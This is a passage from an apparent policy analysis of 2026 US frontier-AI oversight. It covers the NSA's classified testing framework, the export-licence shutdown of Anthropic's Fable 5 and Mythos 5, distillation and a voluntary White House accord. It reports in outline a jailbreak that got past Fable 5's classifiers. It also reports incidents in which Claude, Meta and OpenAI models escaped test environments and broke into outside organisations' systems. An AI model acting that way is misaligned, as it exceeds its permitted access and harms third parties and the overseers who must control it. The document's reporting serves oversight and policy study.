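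A developer may not learn how its model scored, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that this part of the system is not voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that agencies setting a federal standard normally publish a proposal and take comments on it, which they cannot do with a secret threshold. Like NSPM-11, the order creates no rights that companies can enforce in court.

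The label has no automatic consequence, however. What follows is voluntary, and a developer can do three things:

1. It can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is likely to count as covered.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect its trade secrets and keep the model secure.
3. It can work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

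The order's 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. News reports often describe the period as the last month before public release. A developer that followed the whole sequence would give the model first to the government, then to a chosen group such as banks and utilities, and then to everyone else. This turns Project Glasswing into a government procedure, with officials helping to pick the members.

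Under its final clause, Section 3 of the order cannot be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause applies only to that section, and elsewhere the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Within weeks, the administration used one of those powers, export law, against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Staying out may also hurt companies. Levi and colleagues warn that a developer that declines could be at a disadvantage when it competes for government contracts or wants to be a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers take part, courts and customers may come to see participation as the normal standard of care. The Biden White House had already obtained voluntary promises from developers in 2023 to test their models before release. The new arrangement differed in that an intelligence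 agency would set the standard and keep it secret.

### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The report, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources, who said the instruction reflected growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would go on testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called the week before for the government to strengthen CAISI.

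Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. In his *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he supports a role for the NSA and praises its expertise, but he also makes a national security case for publishing, which the debate over secrecy often overlooks. He argues that published evaluations help researchers improve their own tests, and cites CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid its security flaws.

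Despite the pause, the results of the July test of Kimi K3 by CAISI and the British institute became public, including the scores of American models. But officials now decide what to release to the public.

### The August framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but declined to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official responded that the government was not going to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

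Officials went through the text with companies at the White House on August 4. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft attended, along with some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). But only a handful of companies were present for the discussion of the framework itself, according to a source cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

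It is unclear what the companies committed to. Nolan writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, whereas Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. Both may be right, since a company can accept the rules in a meeting without signing anything or promising to submit a particular model. The government has not published a list of participants.

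The framework's contents are known only from people who attended or heard about the meetings. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Its sources said the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. Under the order, by contrast, only hacking ability counts. "National security risks" could also include biological weapons, for example, though outsiders cannot tell whether the drafters intended that.

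| Subject | In the published order | In the framework, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | Exempt |
| When to submit | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | As close to launch-ready as possible |
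| Who reviews | The NSA director decides which models count | Officials from several agencies |
| Protection of the model | Confidentiality and security conditions, with no details | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | The government and developers choose them together | Not disclosed |

The limit on employees' access could be the most important item in the table. Nolan takes it to mean that a developer's staff would have limited use of a model while the government examines it, but the sources' wording is vague and could also refer to government employees. If Nolan is right, the framework would for the first time restrict a developer's internal use of an unreleased model, though only for up to 30 days and with the company's consent.

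The exemption for open-weight models is harder to defend as a security measure. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights. The open models that worry Washington most come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be unlikely to hand them to the NSA even without the exemption. The exemption removes a burden for American developers of open models, but some told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials said at the August meeting they might extend the framework to open models.

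### What the NSA means by "all the models"

At a conference in late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models," and added that the agency would use that access. He did not say which models the agency already used, or whether any developer had given it one before release. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* explains that "access" could mean using a model through the developer's ordinary hosted service, installing a copy in a government system, or receiving a model for security testing. His statement is consistent with all three, so it does not establish that the testing programme was operating.

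The NSA decides which AI models are dangerous enough at hacking to need a review, and it also wants to use them. Current and former officials told The New York Times that the agency was trying out Mythos on the defences of American military networks and assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

A good reason to combine the two jobs is that few people outside the NSA know as much about breaking into computers. But an agency that gathers intelligence through software flaws may want some of them left unfixed, while the software's users want them fixed. The NSA could also use early access to a powerful model to plan operations with it. The order requires conditions on how the government may use a model it receives for review, and these should cover whether the NSA may do that, but the public can't read them because they are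 in the framework.

Kosiba said that people at the agency would always check that its use of AI complied with surveillance law. Outsiders cannot test this promise of internal control.

### Who sees the results

The arrangements of 2026 differ most in how far the results travel beyond the agency that runs the tests.

| Arrangement | Agencies | Congress | Outside researchers | Customers | The public |
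|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April | NSA and CAISI had the model early; CISA did not | Same as the public | The UK institute tested the model | Selected organisations could try it themselves | Anthropic's model card and the UK results |
| CAISI agreements, May | CAISI and agencies it works with | No announced duty to report | What CAISI publishes | What CAISI publishes | What CAISI publishes, with reports paused in June |
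| Classified benchmark, June | NSA, Treasury, CISA and those they consult | No report required | "As appropriate" | Nothing | Nothing |
| August framework | Officials from several agencies | No report required | No known role | Trusted partners get the model early, but perhaps not the findings | Nothing official |

Project Glasswing served the public best, although Anthropic ran it and had no obligation to publish anything. The company published 244 pages, but it could decide to publish nothing next time. The British results were useful because Anthropic's account of its own product needs checking.

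Congress is in a weaker position than its formal powers suggest. Its intelligence committees can demand classified briefings, but they first have to know what to ask for. Senator Budd's letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that CAISI had stopped publishing, so he was relying on a newspaper's unnamed sources to learn what a civilian agency had been told to do.

Customers, such as a hospital choosing between two AI products, have no official way to find out whether the government tested either product or what it found. Foreign governments may be in the same position. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any of them could qualify as trusted partners.

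By Bovens's three questions, the programme gives officials facts they did not have before and lets them form a judgement, but does not itself give them power to act on it. If they act under another law, a court or a committee will want to know what the tests found, and the government can answer that the findings are secret.

### The argument over secrecy

That summer, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during testing, which increased demand for independent checks. Most people in the debate now agreed that someone other than the developer should test these models, but they disagreed about how much everyone else should know.

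Secrecy is easiest to justify for the test tasks. A realistic hacking test may contain working attacks or flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing it would make them available to criminals. Developers could also train their models on published questions, as Clark had told Congress, which would make the scores mean little. Publishing a precise threshold might reveal to a hostile government what the NSA considers a serious threat and, by implication, what it can defend against. Companies are also likely to share more with officials they trust to keep trade secrets.

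These reasons apply less to results, and hardly at all to rules. Findings can be published without giving away the answers, as the British institute did when it described the kinds of test it gave Mythos and how well the model did. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review lasts or how officials choose a trusted partner, though a list of the partners' names might help spies looking for a copy of the model. The White House gave no security reason for withholding the framework, and declined to comment when Axios asked about it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling".

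Dean Ball made the broadest argument against secrecy. He had been the main staff author of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, and in June 2026 he was about to join OpenAI. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said that the order could lead to the government restricting access to the best models, so that "the public doesn't really know what's happening at the frontier". He said a government monopoly on those models could produce "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective", and that he would say so whoever was president.

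His other reason was the quality of decisions. Ball thinks a society processes information by having millions of people work on a new problem at once and correct one another. "When you centralize everything and make it private, it's much more brittle," he said. He estimated that about 20 people were improvising the government's policy and that 15 of them did not know much about AI. He called the NSA's skill excellent and did not blame the officials, but he wanted Congress and the public involved because he thought no small group could do this well.

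Ball spoke for himself, and the podcast's host said that OpenAI had not reviewed the interview. But Ball was about to join the company, which would lose sales if the government restricted its models, so he had an interest in the subject. He started on July 6, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). In August, he launched a blog for his new team. Its central question, according to Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), is how to restructure a free society so that it preserves individual rights. The post carries a notice that the views are his and not the company's.

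Ball's warning goes further than the order. Nothing in Section 3 lets the government keep a model from the public, and the section's last clause rules out a licensing system. For a monopoly to develop, officials would have to use other powers or informal pressure. The White House used such pressure when it objected to expanding Glasswing, though the objection apparently did not work for long. Ball was also slightly wrong that the details of the testing programme would be classified. The order classified only the benchmark and threshold, but the White House withheld the rest, so in practice he was right.

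Later events support his second argument more strongly. The framework apparently left "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" undefined, and developers of open models could not tell whether they were allowed to submit them. Public comment tends to expose such gaps early. The three companies that commented on the draft could have raised them too, but a large developer in regular contact with officials can cope with a vague rule more easily than a small one.

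Critics with very different aims wanted the framework's text published. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, feared a "de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than Biden's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, thinks the framework may demand too little. It wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Neither Thierer nor the group can show that their concern is justified without the text. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

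The AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* objects that the framework, judging by what has leaked, ignores many of the main AI safety concerns. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to take the safety of AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Letting outside auditors see the tests could supply that evidence without making the tests public. The White House and several developers took up this idea in the autumn.

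By early September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The White House had still not released it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

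## June 2026: The United States requires an export licence for an AI model

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that export law required it to have a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, President Trump's executive order had disclaimed any licensing system for frontier models. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the licence requirement the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. It is doubtful that export law gives Lutnick this power, but no court ruled on the question because he lifted the requirement after 18 days.

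### From chips to weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. From 2022 it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a gap in those rules, which generally still allowed a company that could not buy the chips to rent time on them over the internet.

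In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule capped chip exports, which developers argued about that spring, and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Companies had 120 days to comply, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). In May, days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule would have applied to sending a copy of the weights abroad, but not to a foreign customer's use of the model on its developer's servers.

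BIS can also impose a licence requirement without writing a rule, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The letters usually concerned particular buyers and often came before a broader public rule.

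An export can also take place entirely inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person in Texas, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different protections. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

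Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past the classifiers. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable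 5* (2026), that it was shutting off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained restricted. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list of approved organisations contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

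**June 30.** Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and report them to the government
- work with the government on how it releases current and future models
- disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos

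Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic failed to do these things or if circumstances changed.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It said it would supply staff and computing power for government testing, and share its threat reports with the government before publishing them. The June 2 order had made early access voluntary, but Anthropic was promising it to a government that had just shut down its best product and could do so again.

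The company also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. As a result, Fable 5 refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited a regulation and a statute, and neither clearly covers what he did.

The regulation, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, or support work on weapons for them. The countries include China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela, as well as embargoed states such as Iran and North Korea. Applications under this section face a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement would have been close to a ban for most foreign users.

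It is easy to believe that a hostile intelligence service would want Mythos, given what the model can do. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that this part of the government's case has a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. BIS could answer that a ban limited to Russians would achieve little, because a Russian officer can easily open an account under a false nationality. That is a reasonable point about the internet, but accepting it would extend a power over specific exports to all exports.

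Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an is-informed letter is one way to impose them. However, the section applies only to technology that the government has identified under the preceding subsection, which calls for a regular process involving the departments of defence, energy and state, with a period for public comment. To rely on this section, Commerce would have to show that such a process had already covered models like Fable 5.

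Both grounds also apply only to controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Missile blueprints, for example, qualify because they help someone build the missile. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick did not identify the item that Fable 5 was necessary to develop, produce or use. The firm adds that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

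### Is using a model an export?

For 17 years, BIS had told companies that letting foreigners use a computer over the internet was generally not an export. It said this in three advisory opinions, which respond to questions from particular companies but are relied on by the whole industry.

BIS (2009) advised that renting out computing power was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. It added that the provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. In 2011 BIS told cloud companies that they did not need deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS concluded that "there is no export of software" when foreign users run a program on an American server without downloading it.

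Lutnick's letter nevertheless treated access to a model as an export. Anthropic cannot check nationalities partly because, under the earlier advice, it never had to ask where its customers were from and so had little reason to build a system for finding out.

The government can still make a case under the older opinions. In 2014 BIS wrote that there "may be export of technology" when a server returns results to a foreign user. The 2009 opinion concerned a company that could not see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the model and can monitor its use. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary for, say, building a hacking tool that export law already covers. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but to justify controlling all access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's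 filters could not reliably stop them.

Suppose an engineer in Paris opens Fable 5 in a browser and asks it to find the error in a spreadsheet formula. The model runs on Anthropic's servers and returns a few lines of text, so she never receives the weights or the source code. Under the 2014 reasoning, Anthropic has not exported any software to her. It might have exported technology if the model had given her attack code, but advice on a spreadsheet is not controlled. Under the June 12 letter, however, Anthropic needed a licence even to help her with the spreadsheet.

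The government's case is strongest for someone who works directly with Fable's weights, such as a Canadian researcher on a temporary visa who improves the model's defences at Anthropic in San Francisco. The weights are the technology, and giving her access to them is plausibly a "release" inside the United States, which the law would treat as an export to Canada. Few exports to Canada need a licence, so her nationality would normally cause Anthropic little trouble, but Lutnick's worldwide requirement included Canada. The restriction would no longer apply to her if she became a permanent resident.

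The same researcher might instead use the model through an ordinary chat window, as a customer does. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this would not be a release, because BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself reveal it. Commerce would then have no authority over that use, even though she works for the developer.

| What the government controls | Engineer in Paris, using a browser | Canadian researcher, working with the weights |
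|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unaffected, because they stay on the server | Needs a licence |
| Dangerous answers | Needs a licence only for those answers | Needs a licence |
| All access, as on June 12 | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

Controlling the weights, the option with the best legal basis, would therefore have left the public service running but denied some of Anthropic's own staff access to them. Rozenshtein warns that those staff could include the people best able to fix the flaw that worried the government. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks later.

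### Congress asks questions

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked which tests had established the risk, whether Anthropic got a chance to fix the problem first, and whether other models on the market could do the same things. They requested answers by June 26, the day Lutnick began to relax the order.

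Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to issue an is-informed letter. His answer may be enough for the regulation Lutnick cited, but it does not address the statute, which depends on other departments having helped to identify the technology beforehand.

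Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When she asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said that was the job of CAISI, Commerce's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders cannot easily reconcile the two accounts, because officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports that month.

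When asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June 2 order. He was telling developers that they might lose their foreign customers if they stayed out of a voluntary programme.

### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case management software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada who would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "existential" and asked the court to cancel the order.

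Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under export law. It also claimed that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The case could have produced the first ruling on whether using a model is an export, but Legion dropped it after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of the firm's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process".

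Anthropic did not join the suit. It had already sued the government over being excluded from defence work, but this time it thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. Bove points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a public dispute with a government able to switch off its models could have frightened investors.

An order that lasts 18 days is hard to challenge in court. The government may withdraw it in return for promises before a judge can hear the arguments, and the company may prefer making those promises to waiting for a ruling. In Bovens's terms, a judge could have assessed Lutnick's conduct and imposed a consequence, but he never had to defend it in court.

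### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill before Congress suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked the power Lutnick used. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, five months before his letter. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities BIS can license. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

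Lawler and his colleagues were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres. The text the House passed applies to any "foreign person", although one supporter said the bill covered people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The commerce secretary would first have to decide that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. He would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules, but would not need their approval.

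If the bill became law, BIS would have much clearer authority over the engineer in Paris. It would still have to establish that the model is an item subject to export law. The bill also would not set how much evidence officials need before they cut off a service, which was the main complaint about the June order.

An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The new version had yet to pass the Senate on June 25, when the advocacy group FDD Action urged its passage in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*.

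### The reaction in Europe

After the shutdown, European politicians with little else in common called for AI under European control. Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella of the French far right and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined the calls. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was better off without the two models because she considered their safeguards inadequate.

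*What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) argues that the immediate damage was small, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and could do most of the same work, and few European governments had yet built American models deeply into their services. Cyber defence was the exception, because Europe needs the best models to find flaws in its systems before attackers do. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

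In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis argued that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right, since it inconvenienced Americans just as much. But a hospital that loses a service has the same problem whether or not the US government intended it, and companies that sell "sovereign AI" could now cite a real example of the risk.

Shamir suggested that Europe could gain leverage by hosting the data centres that American developers need. This might make Washington hesitate to cut Europe off, but Washington could still do so, because Lutnick's order applied to Anthropic itself, which would have had to obey wherever its servers were.

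In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, recalls that strict controls on night vision equipment and communications satellites encouraged buyers to find other suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives. He sees problems with loose controls too, because technology sold everywhere eventually reaches China and Russia. An abrupt order that lasts 18 days may combine the two problems, since foreign customers learn that they cannot depend on the product and then everyone regains access to it.

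### Security or retaliation?

The government had reason to worry. Fable 5 and the most capable hacking model in the world differ only in their safeguards, and Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's. Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic's success, so it had little to gain from inventing a problem. Baran reports that reviewers at the NSA also had concerns. Sacks said the jailbreak made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

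Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. Fable's classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and the company said the Amazon technique had unblocked only requests within that margin, none of them dangerous. Anthropic tested older, weaker models on the same tasks, and several could find the same flaws. Its first statement did not mention that Fable 5 had also, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model it tried could write that code too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

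The company ran these tests on its own product, but others supported its view. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI". More than 100 security researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering defensive work.

The disagreement arose partly because there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. It might score higher on ease of discovery, because by the company's own account it amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws.

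Export controls suit the problem badly, because a jailbreak works equally well for a criminal in Ohio, whom export law does not cover. The jailbreak also does not explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to trusted organisations and with fewer safeguards. Shamir thinks officials may have wanted to take Fable away from everyone and used export controls because they were the tool available. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

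The charge of retaliation is based mostly on the history between the two sides. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk three months earlier, and the company was still fighting that decision in court. Hegseth celebrated the export order, writing that it proved he was right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

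OpenAI's experience weakens the charge that the government was punishing Anthropic. On June 26, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, a request also reported by Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Officials were therefore worried about more than one company's models. OpenAI agreed and received no order, while Anthropic received one after reportedly refusing. The government may have treated Anthropic differently because of an old quarrel, or only because it refused.

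The public evidence therefore supports a modest security concern, but not a worldwide shutdown. Bad feeling towards Anthropic may have made officials more willing to choose the harshest option, but nobody has shown that this was their reason. The test results requested by the four members of Congress could help settle the matter, particularly if they show that officials compared Fable 5 with its competitors before acting.

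### Distillation and the limits of guarding weights

Jailbreaks are one argument for restricting foreign access to a model, and distillation is another. The Harvard essay predicts that Commerce will use the distillation argument if it ever has to defend its theory in court. The argument is that if a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, giving the rival access is much like giving it the technology.

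To copy the better model, called the teacher, the rival sends it a very large number of questions and collects the answers, including any reasoning the teacher displays. The rival then trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers to the same questions. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 Stanford experiment in which this kind of training cost about $600, compared with $82,000 to train the Meta model the researchers used.

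A rule on weights does not stop distillation because the rival never obtains the teacher's weights. Training gives the student its own weights, while the teacher's stay on the developer's servers. The Diffusion Rule would have made it illegal to send the teacher's weights to Beijing without a licence, but it would not have stopped anyone there from paying for a subscription and saving the model's answers. Chip controls help somewhat more because training the student still takes computing power, though much less than training a model from scratch.

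Elbaum blames distillation for much of Chinese models' progress. On one public leaderboard, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent in 2026. Distillation probably helped, but Chinese developers also do original research, and leaderboard scores don't show how much each contributed.

The legal argument from distillation has a weakness. The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse-engineering ordinary software, which companies distribute in a form that machines can run but people can hardly read. The deemed export rule expressly excludes that form, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to something like the original source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat count as a release of the model.

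Controlling access would stop distillation in principle, but a rival can open accounts under false names or buy answers through a company in another country. A licence requirement based on nationality works only if the developer knows who is using the model. Unusual behaviour, such as thousands of accounts sending systematic questions at all hours, is a better clue, and a developer can block those accounts without cutting off legitimate foreign users. The June order would have prevented distillation of Fable 5 only because it stopped all use of the model.

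Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison officers inside the leading developers. When the officers see a breakthrough, the Pentagon would arrange a period of exclusive military access before the model's public release. This would protect the military's lead during that period, but rivals could start copying the model on the day the public got it. The Pentagon would therefore always have a reason to ask for a longer delay, and the public would not know what it was waiting for.

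## September to December 2026: A voluntary accord, bills in Congress and state law

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a two-page White House document promising to monitor their frontier models and to hire outsiders to check the monitoring. President Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. The accord is public, unlike the framework for classified testing before release.

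The accord is voluntary. In late 2026, American developers' binding duties came mainly from California law and from older laws, such as those on selling shares. Members of Congress had proposed much stronger federal duties, but Congress had not enacted them.

### What the six companies promised

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

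1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that its models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
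4. **An independent committee of the board.** The committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The promise about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

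The scheme resembles the way listed companies check their accounts, with internal auditors, an outside firm and an independent audit committee. But financial auditors need a licence, work to published standards and sign an opinion that shareholders can read. In the United States, a public body also inspects their work. Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, so auditors do not yet have an agreed standard to judge companies against.

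The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then committed to.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
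| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

### Who can enforce the accord

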